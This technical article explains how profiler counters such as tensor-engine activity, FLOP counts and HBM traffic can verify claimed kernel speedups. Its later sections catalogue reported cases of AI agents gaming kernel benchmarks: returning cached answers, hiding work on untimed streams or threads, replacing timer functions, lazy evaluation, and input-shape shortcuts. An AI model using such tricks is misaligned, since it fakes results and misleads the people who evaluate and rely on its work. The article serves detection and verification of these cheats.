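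Other accelerators have similar tools. AMD has the ROCm profiler, and Google has a TPU profiler that displays its results in TensorBoard. Huawei's profiler for its Ascend chips writes one row per operator to a file that *op_summary (Operator Details)* describes. According to Huawei's *AI Core Metrics View*, the profiler can record memory bandwidth, running time, the FLOPs of the vector unit and, separately, those of the Cube unit, which multiplies matrices.

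### Why Nsight Compute runs a kernel several times

A GPU can record only a limited number of hardware counters at once. If a user asks for more, Nsight Compute runs the kernel again and collects a different group of counters in each pass. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* calls this replay. In the default mode, kernel replay, it works as follows:

1. Before the first pass, the profiler saves all the GPU memory that the kernel can access.
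2. The kernel runs while the first group of counters records.
3. The profiler works out which parts of memory the kernel changed.
4. Before every further pass, it restores those parts, so that the kernel starts from the same data each time.
5. It combines the counts from all the passes into one result.

This can be slow. The softmax in the earlier example writes 3.2 GB, and copying that much data back within an A100's memory takes at least 3.2 milliseconds per pass, which is also the minimum time for the softmax itself.

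Restoring the memory also restores anything an earlier kernel left there. If the output buffer held the correct answer before the launch, the answer is there again before every pass, so replay doesn't expose a kernel that relies on it. The counters still record how little work such a kernel does.

Kernel replay runs kernels one at a time, even if the program would normally overlap them on several streams. It also hangs if a kernel has to exchange messages with the CPU while running, because the CPU answers only during the first pass. NVIDIA offers three alternatives:

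| Replay mode | What runs again | Result covers | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel | One kernel | That kernel | No overlap between kernels |
| Application | The whole program | Each kernel | The program must behave identically every time |
| Range | All calls between two markers | The whole range | Some CUDA calls don't work |
| Application range | The whole program | The whole range | The program must behave identically every time |

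Application replay matches launches by kernel name and grid size, then by order. If a program takes a different path on its second run, the profiler may combine tensor-core counts from one piece of work with memory traffic from another, producing a profile that matches no actual run.

Range replay suits verification well because its markers can go exactly where the harness starts and stops its timer. The totals then include every kernel in that interval, on any stream. Range replay can't handle CUDA graphs, the pre-recorded sequences of launches that many fast programs use, but application range replay can. In the latest version of Nsight Compute, which NVIDIA released in November 2026, a script can also look up which graph node produced each result.

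The simplest way to limit replay is to collect fewer metrics. A checker mainly needs the running time, tensor-core activity and HBM bytes, which take far fewer passes than the profiler's full set. If they fit in a single pass, Nsight Compute doesn't save or restore any memory.

### How the profiled run differs from the timed run

Reading hardware counters adds very little overhead. Some other metrics require the profiler to insert extra instructions into the kernel, which slows it a lot. Zarkadas and colleagues warn that this changes a program's behaviour so much that the hardware counters become useless. NVIDIA avoids this problem by collecting these metrics in separate passes. The inserted instructions still distort any running time measured in the same pass, which is one reason to take the speedup from the harness and use the profile only for the chip's activity.

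Clock speed is a common reason that profiles of the same kernel disagree. Nsight Compute locks the GPU's clock by default so that its passes are comparable, and it used to lock it at the base frequency. NVIDIA's *Updates in 2025.4.1* lists an option to lock newer GPUs at the higher boost frequency, and *Updates in 2026.1.1* lists this as the new default. Two people who profile the same kernel with different versions of Nsight Compute can therefore get different running times. The number of matrix instructions doesn't depend on the clock, so instruction counts are better evidence than times when the clocks differ.

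The speed of Trainium's tensor engine also varies. According to AWS's *Summary Viewer*, the engine on the second and third generations starts at roughly half its maximum utilisation to avoid sudden swings in current. It takes about 3 microseconds to reach full speed on Trainium2 and 1.6 on Trainium3, and it slows again after an idle gap. This hardly affects a kernel that runs for milliseconds, but one that multiplies in short bursts may never reach full speed. The profile reports the throttling separately, so a checker can allow for it.

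HBM totals depend on what is already in the cache. Nsight Compute normally clears the GPU's caches before each pass, but a harness may not. On an H100, which has a 50 MB cache, a kernel with 20 MB of inputs might read all 20 MB from HBM under the profiler and almost nothing in the timed loop, and both measurements would be correct.

Profiling on Trainium takes up part of the chip's memory, about 5 GB of HBM on Trainium2 according to AWS's glossary, so a program that nearly fills the memory may not fit while the profiler is running. An optional setting labels each transfer with the name of its tensor, which helps to show what a kernel loaded. This setting adds DMA traffic of its own, and AWS warns that it can overflow a queue and cause the execution to time out if the program generates many transfers at run time. The checker can capture one profile without the labels to get the totals and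 another with them to get the tensor names.

Individual metrics can also be wrong. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, Nsight Compute now shows a warning on one chip, the GB10B, that a metric may overstate the use of the special function unit in kernels that calculate exponentials, such as a softmax. Neuron Explorer lists trace-processing warnings in a table, which AWS advises users to check first.

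Some random variation remains after all these controls, and repeating the capture several times shows how large it is. For most kernels, instruction counts should be identical from run to run, HBM bytes should vary slightly and times should vary most. If the instruction count changes between runs with the same inputs, the change needs an explanation, because the kernel may be taking different execution paths.

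### Four measures of utilisation

People use "utilisation" for several different measurements that monitoring tools and profilers report as percentages. Only some of these depend on whether the chip did any arithmetic.

The earlier example, multiplying a 4096 × 8192 matrix by an 8192 × 8192 one on a core of the first Trainium chip, needs 550 GFLOP. Suppose the kernel runs for 10 milliseconds in an 11-millisecond observation period, and the tensor engine is active for 8.5 of those 10 milliseconds and does another 137 GFLOP to transpose tiles. At its peak rate of 92 trillion FLOPs a second, the engine could do 920 GFLOP in 10 milliseconds.

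| Measure | Formula | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device busy | Time with any kernel running / observation time | 10 / 11 = 91% |
| Engine utilisation | Engine's active time / kernel's running time | 8.5 / 10 = 85% |
| Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) | Matrix FLOPs executed / (peak rate × running time) | 687 / 920 = 75% |
| Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) | Matrix FLOPs the operation needs / (peak rate × running time) | 550 / 920 = 60% |

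The figure for how busy the device is provides the weakest evidence, because a kernel that only copies data or waits in a loop also keeps the device busy. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, a guide to NVIDIA's data-centre monitoring software, lists this figure separately from tensor core and main memory activity.

Engine utilisation shows that an engine was processing instructions, but not how much arithmetic each instruction did. A multiplication that uses only 32 of the tensor engine's 128 rows counts as active time just as one using all 128 does, though it does a quarter of the arithmetic. HFU reflects this difference because it counts FLOPs.

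MFU is the most misleading of the four for this purpose. Engineers use it to see how much of a chip's capacity goes into useful work, but they often calculate the FLOPs in the numerator from the model's definition instead of measuring them. If another kernel copies data for 7 milliseconds and multiplies nothing, its engine utilisation and HFU are zero, but its calculated MFU is 550 / 644, or 85%. That is higher than the 60% for the kernel that does the intended computation. When a kernel does the intended computation, its HFU is at least as high as its MFU, unless it uses a method such as Strassen's that needs fewer operations.

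Neuron Explorer has several MFU fields. The one to use for checking a kernel is `mfu_inst_estimated_percent`, which is based on the FLOPs that the tensor engine executed, excluding transposes. Another field takes its FLOPs from the compiler's description of the model. NKI kernels have no such description, so that field is always zero for them, even if the tensor engine was busy. Most fields with "percent" in their names contain fractions, so 0.45 means 45%, and a script that flags values below 5, intending 5%, would flag every kernel.

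The peak rate in the formula must also match the number format. Neuron Explorer's HFU field divides by the 16-bit peak, but the tensor engine is four times slower on ordinary 32-bit numbers. A 32-bit kernel running at the engine's full speed would therefore show an HFU of only about 25%.

Activity and rate also differ for data movement. Neuron Explorer counts DMA as active whenever at least one packet is moving. If one of a core's sixteen DMA engines ran continuously while the others were idle, DMA would be active 100% of the time but use only about 6% of the engines' combined bandwidth. A claim that a kernel moved a lot of data should be based on the number of bytes transferred.

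### Averages over many units

A Trainium core has a single tensor engine, but a large GPU spreads its tensor cores over many streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the repeated blocks that run a kernel's threads. Nsight Compute combines the SMs' counters into a sum, average, minimum and maximum. An average tensor-core activity of 40% could mean that every SM was active 40% of the time, or that 40% of the SMs were fully active and the rest were idle.

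The choice of denominator can hide idle SMs. Nsight Compute reports many rates as a percentage of peak both over a unit's active cycles and over all elapsed cycles. If only 10 of 100 SMs receive work and their tensor cores run at 80% of peak, the active-cycle figure is 80% and the elapsed-cycle figure is 8%. A checker should use elapsed cycles because they account for the whole chip throughout the run.

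NVIDIA's older profilers reported values for each hardware unit separately, but the company dropped this starting with its Turing GPUs (2018). Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* that the separate values still reach the computer's memory. NVIDIA's software stores them, lightly scrambled, in an undocumented buffer and combines them before showing the user anything. Wang and colleagues worked out the buffer's layout and built UnitSight, a profiler that reads the value for each SM, each slice of the level-2 cache and each memory channel.

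Wang and colleagues validated UnitSight in two ways on an H20 GPU. They first recombined the per-unit values and compared the results with NVIDIA's own figures from the same buffer. About 44,000 metrics for SMs and their subdivisions, about 29,000 for the level-1 cache, and the metrics for the other units all matched exactly. This shows that UnitSight decodes the numbers correctly, but the sums would match even if it assigned values to the wrong units, so they also wrote kernels with known activity. One gave each SM a different amount of work and recorded the cycles from inside the kernel. UnitSight's counts differed from these records by a median of 0.0% and at most 0.2%. Another kernel read data from a single slice of the level-2 cache. They ran this test for every slice, and UnitSight attributed at least 99.99% of the accesses to the correct slice each time. They report no such test for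 the memory channels.

An average across SMs can hide an uneven division of work. In a case study with UnitSight, a version of FlashAttention-3 used for generating text took 359 microseconds on an H20. The kernel divides its work into 128 tiles for 78 SMs, so 50 SMs process two tiles each and 28 process one. UnitSight showed that the SMs with two tiles executed about twice as many instructions as the others. Splitting the work more evenly reduced the time to 319 microseconds.

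Nsight Compute diagnosed the same kernel as limited by memory latency and too few active threads. It had averaged waiting times across all threads, although some only load data and others only calculate. Wang and colleagues changed the memory layout in response, but the kernel got no faster. UnitSight, which can also read counters at chosen points inside a kernel, showed that the tensor cores were the real limit, running at about 88% of their peak during the calculating steps. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic cut the original time to 223 microseconds.

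The sum over all SMs is still the most important number for checking a claimed speedup, because a kernel that skips half its tiles executes about half the matrix instructions, however it distributes them. Per-unit values become useful when the total is right but the average activity is unexpectedly low, since they can show that an uneven division of work left some SMs idle. The minimum and maximum in Nsight Compute hint at this without any special tool. In the FlashAttention-3 example, the maximum instruction count would be about twice the minimum, though these numbers wouldn't show how many SMs were in each group.

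UnitSight's readings from inside a kernel are weaker evidence than its ordinary per-unit totals, because the checker has to add instructions to the kernel to get those readings, so the profiled kernel is not the one the harness scored.

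## Interpreting idle compute units alongside heavy memory transfer

When a kernel copies a stored answer instead of multiplying two matrices, its profile shows the DMA engines moving hundreds of megabytes while the tensor engine is almost idle. A legitimate kernel can have the same profile if its operation involves little matrix arithmetic. AWS's *NKI Performance Optimizations*, a tuning guide for Trainium programmers, includes a figure captioned "Busy DMA engines with relatively idle compute engines" and treats the pattern as an ordinary performance problem. A checker therefore has to compare the profile with the work the operation requires before treating it as evidence of a false speedup.

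### Operations that need little matrix arithmetic

A large matrix multiplication needs far more time for arithmetic than for data movement because it uses every number many times. When a kernel multiplies a 4096 × 5120 matrix by a 5120 × 12,288 one, each entry of the left matrix is used in 12,288 products and each entry of the right matrix in 4096. A copy uses each number once and calculates nothing. An elementwise operation such as SiLU does a few calculations per number, and Trainium's vector and scalar engines handle these. A lookup, such as fetching the stored vector for each word in a text, only moves rows.

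The table gives the minimum times for four operations on 32-bit numbers on one core of the first Trainium chip, based on the peak rates that Zhang and colleagues list for NKIBench.

| Operation | Matrix arithmetic | Data transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply a 4096 × 5120 matrix by a 5120 × 12,288 one | 21.7 ms | 1.22 ms |
| Multiply a single row of 5120 numbers by the same right-hand matrix | 0.005 ms | 0.57 ms |
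| SiLU on a 4096 × 7168 matrix | None | 0.53 ms |
| Look up 4096 rows of 5120 numbers | None | 0.38 ms |

Only the large multiplication should keep the tensor engine busy. The single-row multiplication uses the same right-hand matrix, but its arithmetic on the tensor engine takes less than 1% as long as the transfer. With this right-hand matrix, arithmetic takes longer than the transfer once the left matrix has about 110 rows.

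The three memory-bound tasks in NKIBench are SiLU, RoPE and AdamW. RoPE rotates vectors to encode each word's position, and AdamW updates a model's weights during training. None of the three requires a matrix product, so the profile of a kernel that does the intended computation should show an idle tensor engine.

### A multiplication that only moves data

The large multiplication in the table, an NKIBench task, needs 515 GFLOP of arithmetic and at least 537 MB of memory traffic. A kernel that read both inputs and wrote an output of the right size, without multiplying anything, could finish in 1.2 milliseconds. It would be about 18 times faster than the fastest possible kernel that does the multiplication, and 29 times faster than NKIBench's 35.3-millisecond starting kernel.

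The running time alone is enough to reject that result, because 1.2 milliseconds is far below the roofline bound of 21.7. Profiles are more useful for kernels that stay above the bound. Suppose a kernel works at the same pace as NKIBench's starting kernel but leaves out a quarter of the products. It would finish in about 26.5 milliseconds, a believable speedup of 1.33, but would execute only 387 GFLOP. Another kernel could copy a stored answer and then wait until 25 milliseconds have passed, which would also give a believable running time without ever using the tensor engine.

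However badly the rest of a kernel performs, the tensor engine has to be active for at least the minimum matrix time, *T*(matrix). This sets a minimum engine utilisation for an honest kernel, which rises with the claimed speedup:

least utilisation = speedup × *T*(matrix) / *T*(reference)

With the 35.3-millisecond kernel as the reference, a kernel that does the intended computation must keep the tensor engine active for a fraction of its runtime equal to at least 0.615 times its speedup. That is 62% of the time to match the reference, 80% for a speedup of 1.3, and all the time for a speedup of about 1.63. If the engine is active only 10% of the time, doing the intended computation must take at least 217 milliseconds, about six times as long as the reference. A kernel that is fast on this task while its tensor engine is mostly idle is therefore suspect.

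A fixed utilisation threshold would be a poor substitute for this calculation because many kernels that do their intended computation are inefficient. Zhang and colleagues report that three successive human-written versions of an NKI tutorial kernel for Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer, reached 28.4%, 30.1% and 52.7% of peak throughput. A sample RoPE kernel reached 21.1%.

### Executed and required FLOPs

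The checker should first compare the matrix work the chip executed with the 2*mnk* FLOPs needed to multiply an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix. On Trainium, `hardware_flops` minus `transpose_flops` should be about 515 billion for this task. The instruction count provides a rougher check, because the kernel needs 30,720 full-sized passes, or more if some are smaller.

Transposes can hide missing work if they are not subtracted from `hardware_flops`. Transposing the whole left matrix once takes 5.4 GFLOP, about 1% of the required work. A kernel might transpose it again for each of the 24 column blocks of the output, which would take 129 GFLOP. If that kernel also skipped a quarter of the real products, its `hardware_flops` would still come to 515 GFLOP, matching the required work.

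An honest kernel can execute more FLOPs than the operation requires, for several reasons:

- Data movement. The tensor engine also broadcasts data across SBUF by multiplying. These FLOPs are part of `hardware_flops`, and subtracting the transposes may not remove them.
- Recomputation. In one of Zhang and colleagues' searches, a kernel for a batched multiplication followed by softmax kept spilling intermediate results to HBM. The agents stopped the spilling by calculating a product twice, and a later version removed the need for the second calculation.
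- Padding. *Accelerating High-Order Finite Element Simulations at Extreme Scale with FP64 Tensor Cores* (2026) describes a physics simulation that multiplies a 25 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 5 one, using a GPU instruction built for 8 × 4 and 4 × 8. Padding the shapes to fit means 1,024 multiply-adds for 500 useful ones. Moving the work to tensor cores raised the utilisation of the arithmetic units from 14% to 54% but made the kernel only 1.5 times faster, mainly because of this waste.

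A count below 2*mnk* is more serious. The kernel may have skipped products or done them somewhere the profile didn't cover. The count can also be low for a legitimate reason, such as known zeros in the inputs or Strassen's algorithm, which would reduce it to 451 GFLOP if applied once. Neither of these could bring the count for two dense matrices close to zero. The kernel's source code should show which explanation is right.

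### Active time and number formats

The tensor engine must also have been active long enough to do the counted FLOPs, which takes at least 21.7 milliseconds at the 32-bit peak rate. If the profile shows all 515 GFLOP but only 6 milliseconds of active time, the kernel probably multiplied in a 16-bit format, which needs at least 5.6 milliseconds for the same work. If the kernel had skipped products instead, the FLOP count would also be low.

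Percentages of peak throughput can mislead a checker. *When Profilers Mislead You* (Wingert, 2025) describes a matrix multiplication kernel that Nsight Compute reported at 47% of peak compute throughput on a consumer Blackwell GPU. Several attempts to speed it up gained almost nothing, and PyTorch's own kernel was exactly as fast. The threads that did the arithmetic were mostly waiting for the tensor cores, which were already working as fast as they could. Switching the running totals from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers made the kernel about 30% faster.

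The 47% was probably calculated against a peak rate that the tensor cores can't reach when accumulating in 32 bits. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that the kernel skipped half the arithmetic. Profiling the reference kernel helps prevent this mistake, because a reference that does all the arithmetic in the same format should show a similarly low percentage.

### Traffic efficiency

Zhang and colleagues measure how much of a kernel's data movement is necessary:

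traffic efficiency = minimum traffic / (bytes read from HBM + bytes written to HBM)

The minimum traffic is the combined size of the inputs and outputs. Dividing it by the actual traffic gives a value near 1 for an efficient kernel, but also for a kernel that moves the right amount of data and multiplies nothing. Kernels that do the full multiplication at this size usually score lower, because the two inputs take up 336 MB and SBUF holds only 24 MiB, so they have to load some data repeatedly.

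The table compares four hypothetical kernels for the same task, two of which do the intended computation. One of these two keeps a 2048 × 1024 block of the output on the chip while it works through the inputs. The other computes one 128 × 512 tile of the output at a time and reloads the inputs for each tile.

| Kernel | Traffic | Traffic efficiency | Least transfer time | Matrix FLOPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
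| Reads the inputs and writes an output without multiplying | 537 MB | 100% | 1.2 ms | 0 |
| Copies a stored answer | 403 MB | 133% | 0.9 ms | 0 |
| Multiplies in large blocks | 1.71 GB | 31% | 3.9 ms | 515 billion |
| Multiplies tile by tile | 10.3 GB | 5% | 23.3 ms | 515 billion |

The two kernels that don't multiply have the best traffic efficiency, so the ratio is useful only alongside the FLOP count. A value above 100% is a warning in its own right. On Trainium, where the kernel manages the on-chip memory itself, it means that the kernel didn't read all its inputs or didn't write its whole output. (On a GPU, data left in the cache can have the same effect.)

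Comparing reads and writes separately gives more detail. A kernel that does the intended computation must read at least 336 MB and write at least 201 MB. A kernel that copies a stored answer reads 201 MB and writes 201 MB, so it reads too little even though it writes the expected amount. Lin and colleagues saw agents write GPU kernels that saved a result and only copied it during the timed runs.

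Heavy transfer is itself unusual for a large multiplication. A kernel that takes 35.3 milliseconds and moves only the minimum 537 MB uses 3.5% of the memory bandwidth. If the DMA engines run near full bandwidth throughout, the kernel is moving nearly thirty times as much data as it needs to, and the checker should find out why.

### Work on another engine, stream or device

If the tensor engine did too little work, Trainium's vector and scalar engines could in principle have done the multiplication instead. Even at their combined peak rate, they would take 1.8 seconds to do 515 GFLOP, about 51 times as long as NKIBench's starting kernel takes. Their use could therefore explain an idle tensor engine in a slow kernel, but not in a fast one. The profile would also show the vector and scalar engines active almost continuously.

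On a GPU, this explanation is more plausible because the ordinary arithmetic units are much faster. On an H100, a large matrix multiplication takes only about seven times as long in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic as on the tensor cores in TF32. Programmers sometimes accept the slower speed for greater accuracy.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that AI agents wrote for NVIDIA's B200. The kernel scores the earlier tokens (words or parts of words) in a text and picks the 2,048 that a language model should attend to. The benchmark accepts only the same choices as the reference, and small rounding differences could change them, so the kernel calculates the scores with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic instead of tensor cores. In a profile of one input, the scoring step reached only 9.66% of the GPU's peak compute throughput, partly because three of the four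 texts in the batch were too short to need scoring.

Even NVIDIA's own libraries may leave the tensor cores idle. *New GPU developments in the Madgraph CUDACPP plugin* (2025), a report on particle-physics software, compares a hand-written kernel with NVIDIA's cuBLAS library on an A100. The hand-written kernel showed 0.0% tensor-core activity, and the cuBLAS version used the tensor cores significantly only when the programmers explicitly enabled TF32. A checker who finds idle tensor cores in a 32-bit GPU kernel should therefore look at the counters for the ordinary arithmetic units, and at the reference implementation, before suspecting a problem.

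The multiplication may also have run on a different stream. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which describes a system that learned to write kernels by reinforcement learning, reports that 82 of 250 early kernels created extra streams that the timer didn't cover. The system appeared to achieve an 18-fold speedup overall. If a profile of such a kernel covers only the timed stream, the tensor cores may look idle. A profile of the whole GPU would include the multiplication, which shows that the kernel did the work but the timer didn't measure it. Similarly, a kernel could use the second core of a Trainium chip or the computer's CPU, so the checker should profile all the cores and look for unexpected transfers to and from the CPU.

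### An honest kernel at 7.78% utilisation

Zhang and colleagues show part of a search in which a language model reads a kernel's profile and plans an improvement. The kernel did its intended computation, but its hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) was 7.78% and it wrote 1.07 GB to memory. The model identified memory as the bottleneck. It found that the code transposed the same block of data sixteen times, and proposed doing this once, outside the loop.

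The numbers fit NKIBench's batched multiplication, which multiplies 16 pairs of 4096 × 64 and 64 × 4096 matrices, though Zhang and colleagues don't name the operation. The 16 outputs take up 1.07 GB in 32-bit numbers, so a correct kernel must write at least that much. The multiplications need 34.4 GFLOP. Doing them in the task's listed running time of 4.6 milliseconds would use about 8% of the 16-bit peak on which HFU is based. If this was the operation, the profile roughly matches the work the task requires.

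The same HFU of 7.78% would be alarming for the 4096 × 5120 × 12,288 multiplication if the kernel ran as fast as NKIBench's starting version, which takes 35.3 milliseconds. The kernel would have done only about 252 GFLOP in that time, less than half of the required amount. A kernel that did the full multiplication at that HFU would need at least 72 milliseconds. The 1.07 GB of writes would be more than five times the size of the output, so the kernel would also have to write intermediate results to memory.

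### Separating the innocent explanations

Repeated loading is easy to recognise because the bytes read from HBM are several times the size of the inputs, while the FLOP count still matches the full computation. AWS's profiler marks these transfers on the timeline and gives the tensor's name, its size and how often the kernel reloaded it. In AWS's example, a kernel loaded one input about seven times.

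Spilling happens when intermediate results don't fit in SBUF and the compiler moves them to HBM and back. The profile records this traffic separately, as `spill_save_bytes` and `spill_reload_bytes`. AWS recommends investigating if spilling accounts for more than about 30% of the traffic between SBUF and HBM. A kernel that only copies a stored answer has no intermediate results, so it shouldn't spill anything. Heavy traffic without spilling or repeated loading is therefore harder to attribute to the intended computation.

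With poor overlap, the tensor engine waits for data instead of working on one tile while the next arrives, so the minimum compute and transfer times add up. The total is 25.6 milliseconds for the kernel that multiplies in large blocks and 45 milliseconds for the kernel that works tile by tile. The tensor engine is active for 21.7 milliseconds in both cases, which is 85% of the first total and 48% of the second.

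A programmer can find out what an idle engine was waiting for by selecting the first instruction after the gap in the timeline and checking which semaphore it waited on. According to AWS, a semaphore whose name starts with "q" belongs to a data transfer, while one named after an engine belongs to a calculation. Some gaps in a large profile aren't real, because the profiler hides some of the instructions to display the profile faster. The "Show unsampled data" setting restores the hidden instructions.

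Very small transfers make the compute units wait longer for data. AWS recommends moving at least 32 KiB per transfer on Trainium and shows a profile in which each transfer moved only 4 bytes, so the DMA engines spent more time on overhead than on moving data.

Small batches reduce the expected amount of computation. When a language model generates text, it usually processes one new token at a time for each user, so most of its multiplications resemble the single-row example, which needs 126 million FLOPs rather than the 515 billion needed for 4096 rows. A profile that is normal for one row would therefore be highly suspicious for 4096.

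Small problems can also leave parts of a GPU idle because the work divides unevenly, as in the FlashAttention-3 example. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), which describes a simulator of language-model inference, gives an example in which nine equal blocks of work on four streaming multiprocessors take a third longer than an even split would. With 1,000 blocks on an H100's 132 multiprocessors, the extra time is less than 6%.

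Some operations need matrix arithmetic only for certain inputs. The token-selection kernel from Luo and colleagues picks 2,048 tokens, so it can select every token in a text of that length or shorter without calculating any scores. This applied to 69 of the benchmark's 128 test cases. The kernel ran between 477 and 5,366 times faster than PyTorch on those cases because the PyTorch reference calculates the scores anyway. A profile of the kernel on these cases should show no matrix work.

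To check that such a shortcut is legitimate, the tester can profile the kernel on a longer text, where the scoring work should appear and the speedup should fall. The speedup did fall, to between 107 and 756 times on the longer test cases. Its size alone couldn't have shown whether the shortcut was legitimate, because agents working on a different kernel in the same project also reported speedups above 1,000 times, and those kernels were returning stored outputs.

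An operation may also consist of several kernels, only some of which multiply matrices. Luo and colleagues profiled a mixture-of-experts layer, a part of a language model that sends each token to a few of many small networks. Two multiplication kernels took 983 of the layer's 1,262 microseconds. Another kernel, which returned the results to their original positions, took 81 microseconds and used 63% of the memory bandwidth but only 24% of the compute throughput. That kernel's profile alone would look suspicious for a matrix-heavy layer, although the totals for the whole layer would not.

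### Evidence that the signature catches fake kernels

No published report appears to describe anyone detecting a fake kernel from idle compute units and heavy memory transfer, and nobody seems to have measured how often this test is wrong. The argument for it is based on the arithmetic above and on what engineers know about kernels that do their intended computation.

Researchers have caught fake kernels in other ways. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel for AMD GPUs that appeared to be 104 times faster than PyTorch but was reading garbage from memory. The company discovered this by checking whether the kernel was deterministic, that is, whether it gave the same output every time for the same input. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) had two language models read the code of 453 kernels that had already passed stricter tests, and confirmed that six were cheating.

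Hari and colleagues came closer to using the signature. They timed every kernel with Nsight Compute, but searched the profiles only for the names of library kernels, to find agents that hadn't written any code of their own. A language model reviewed each kernel's code for other kinds of cheating. Their minimum runtime caught few cheating kernels, because most weren't fast enough to fall below it. A FLOP count might have caught more, including kernels that returned a constant or stored output. The reviewing model flagged such kernels more than 100 times in each experiment with GPT-5.2. A FLOP count would have missed kernels that did the whole multiplication but left out a later step, such as adding a bias.

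This check would miss other fakes too. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes programs that call PyTorch's existing operation and then pass the result through a custom kernel that only copies it. The custom kernel's profile would show only data movement, but a profile of the whole program would show all the required arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues found that language models sometimes sped up a softmax by finding the maximum of only part of each row. This reduces the vector engine's work but not the tensor engine's, so the checker would need to count vector work as well.

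Cheating is also rare, accounting for six of the 453 kernels (1.3%). If a profile check caught all six but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would flag about 22 legitimate kernels. Until someone measures the real error rates, it makes more sense to use the signature to select kernels for closer review than to reject them automatically. The kernels that Hari and colleagues have already classified would be a good test set for this.

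### The four combinations of compute and transfer activity

The table applies to operations that should be dominated by matrix arithmetic. AWS considers an engine well used if it is active at least 90% of the time, and memory well used at 60% of its bandwidth, but these are tuning goals. For verification, "busy" means roughly as active as you would expect from the required work and the running time.

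| Tensor engine | Data transfer | Common honest cause | Reason for suspicion | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busy | Busy | Good overlap, with some repeated loading or spilling | Much of the matrix work consists of transposes or useless products | Subtract transposes and compare with 2*mnk* |
| Busy | Quiet | A large multiplication that reuses data well | Reads or writes are below the minimum | Compare reads with the inputs and writes with the output |
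| Idle | Busy | Small batch, tiny transfers, or severe reloading or spilling in a slow kernel | The kernel is fast, but matrix FLOPs are missing | Calculate the least utilisation for the claimed speedup, then look for work on other engines and streams |
| Idle | Quiet | A tiny task dominated by launch time, or a valid shortcut for certain inputs | The task is large, but the kernel returns almost at once, like the do-nothing kernels that Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found | Profile the whole device and try a larger input |

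## Kinds of false speedup and the traces they leave in a profile

Two kernels can show the same false speedup but have very different profiles. For example, one might never multiply its matrices, while the other multiplies them correctly on a stream that the timer doesn't cover. It therefore helps to sort the documented cases by what happened to the computation. The kernel may have skipped it, done it outside the timed interval, done it once and then copied the result, done only part of it, left it to an existing library, or done it at lower precision than the reference.

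Researchers mostly documented these cases from source code, test results and running times, and didn't publish hardware profiles of the false kernels. The profile traces described here are therefore inferred from what the code did, with two partial exceptions. Hari and colleagues found library kernels by name in real profiles, and Lin and colleagues observed that one kind of stored computation ran in almost no time.

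### Computation never done

The largest false speedup in *KernelBench-Verified*, a study by researchers at Meta and Stanford, was 374x. The task was to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench draws that task's inputs from between 0 and 1, so the correct output is identical to the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input unchanged if it had the shape used in the test, and ran a normal kernel for any other shape.

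The input has 1.61 billion 32-bit numbers, so reading it and writing the output moves 12.9 GB. That takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 GPU used in the study. A kernel that does the full computation could be 374 times faster than the reference only if the reference took at least a second, even though the reference also needs only one pass over the data.

A profile of this program would show an empty launch list and no memory traffic. The idle tensor cores wouldn't indicate a problem, because ReLU never uses them, but the missing 12.9 GB of memory traffic would. An empty launch list is normal for a few operations, such as reshaping a tensor, which PyTorch can often do by changing the tensor's description without moving any data.

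The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found kernels that launched but left the reference's answer in memory. A profile would list the launch of such a kernel but show almost no arithmetic or memory traffic.

Some valid kernels leave nearly the same trace. *KernelBench-Verified* excludes three KernelBench tasks whose output is always zero, including the one that Hari and colleagues dropped. GPT-5.5 detected the constant output in all three and wrote kernels that return zeros, with speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. A profile would show at most a short burst of writes. These kernels are correct for every input, so the fault is in the tasks.

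In other tasks, the kernel skips only the matrix multiplication. *CUDA-L1* reports a 64-fold speedup on the diagonal-matrix task. Tensor cores would be idle in that profile too, but the kernel would still read the matrix and write the whole result. A profile can show that a computation didn't happen, but the checker has to work out separately whether it was necessary.

### Computation outside the timed interval

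The clearest example is the first version of *CUDA-L1*, in which 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8%) ran work on extra streams and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. Training rewarded the system for measured speedup, so it rewarded this loophole even though the kernels' real performance hadn't changed.

The final system, trained with a corrected timer and other safeguards, had a mean speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42. If the 168 kernels without extra streams averaged about 3 times in the first version, the other 82 must have averaged nearly 50 to bring the overall mean to 18. That third of the kernels would then account for almost 90% of the summed speedup.

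A timeline of the whole GPU would show all the expected work, with some kernels still running after the harness stopped its timer. Measuring from when the first kernel starts to when the last one finishes would remove the false gain. Extra streams aren't suspicious in themselves, since legitimate programs use them to run independent work at the same time.

Lin and colleagues found agents hiding work on background threads as well as on extra streams. Other agents replaced the functions that read the timer. Then all the work might run on the usual stream, and the profile would look normal except for a running time much longer than the one the harness recorded.

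Lazy evaluation can also move work outside the timed region. The program returns an object that looks like a tensor but has no data yet, and the calculation starts only when the harness compares the output with the reference. GitHub users found this in kernels from *CUDA-L1*, and Lin and colleagues also observed it. In a profile of a correctness test, the calculation would appear after the function had returned. If the harness doesn't compare outputs in its timed runs, the calculation would never appear in a profile of those runs.

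### Computation done once

Benchmarks run a kernel many times to get a stable running time, so a program can compute the answer once and reuse it. Besides the agents that copied a saved result, Lin and colleagues describe some that stopped calculating after the first successful check. *CUDA-L1* reports kernels that identified an input by its memory address and returned the output stored for that address, even if the numbers there had changed. The stored answer should have been wrong for new inputs, but it was sometimes close enough to pass.

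To detect this, the checker has to compare the first call with later ones. The first call would contain the full computation and keep the tensor engine busy. In later calls the tensor engine would be idle, and the profile would show only a copy that reads and writes as many bytes as the output, or no kernel launch if the program returns the stored tensor itself. An average over all the calls could hide this difference.

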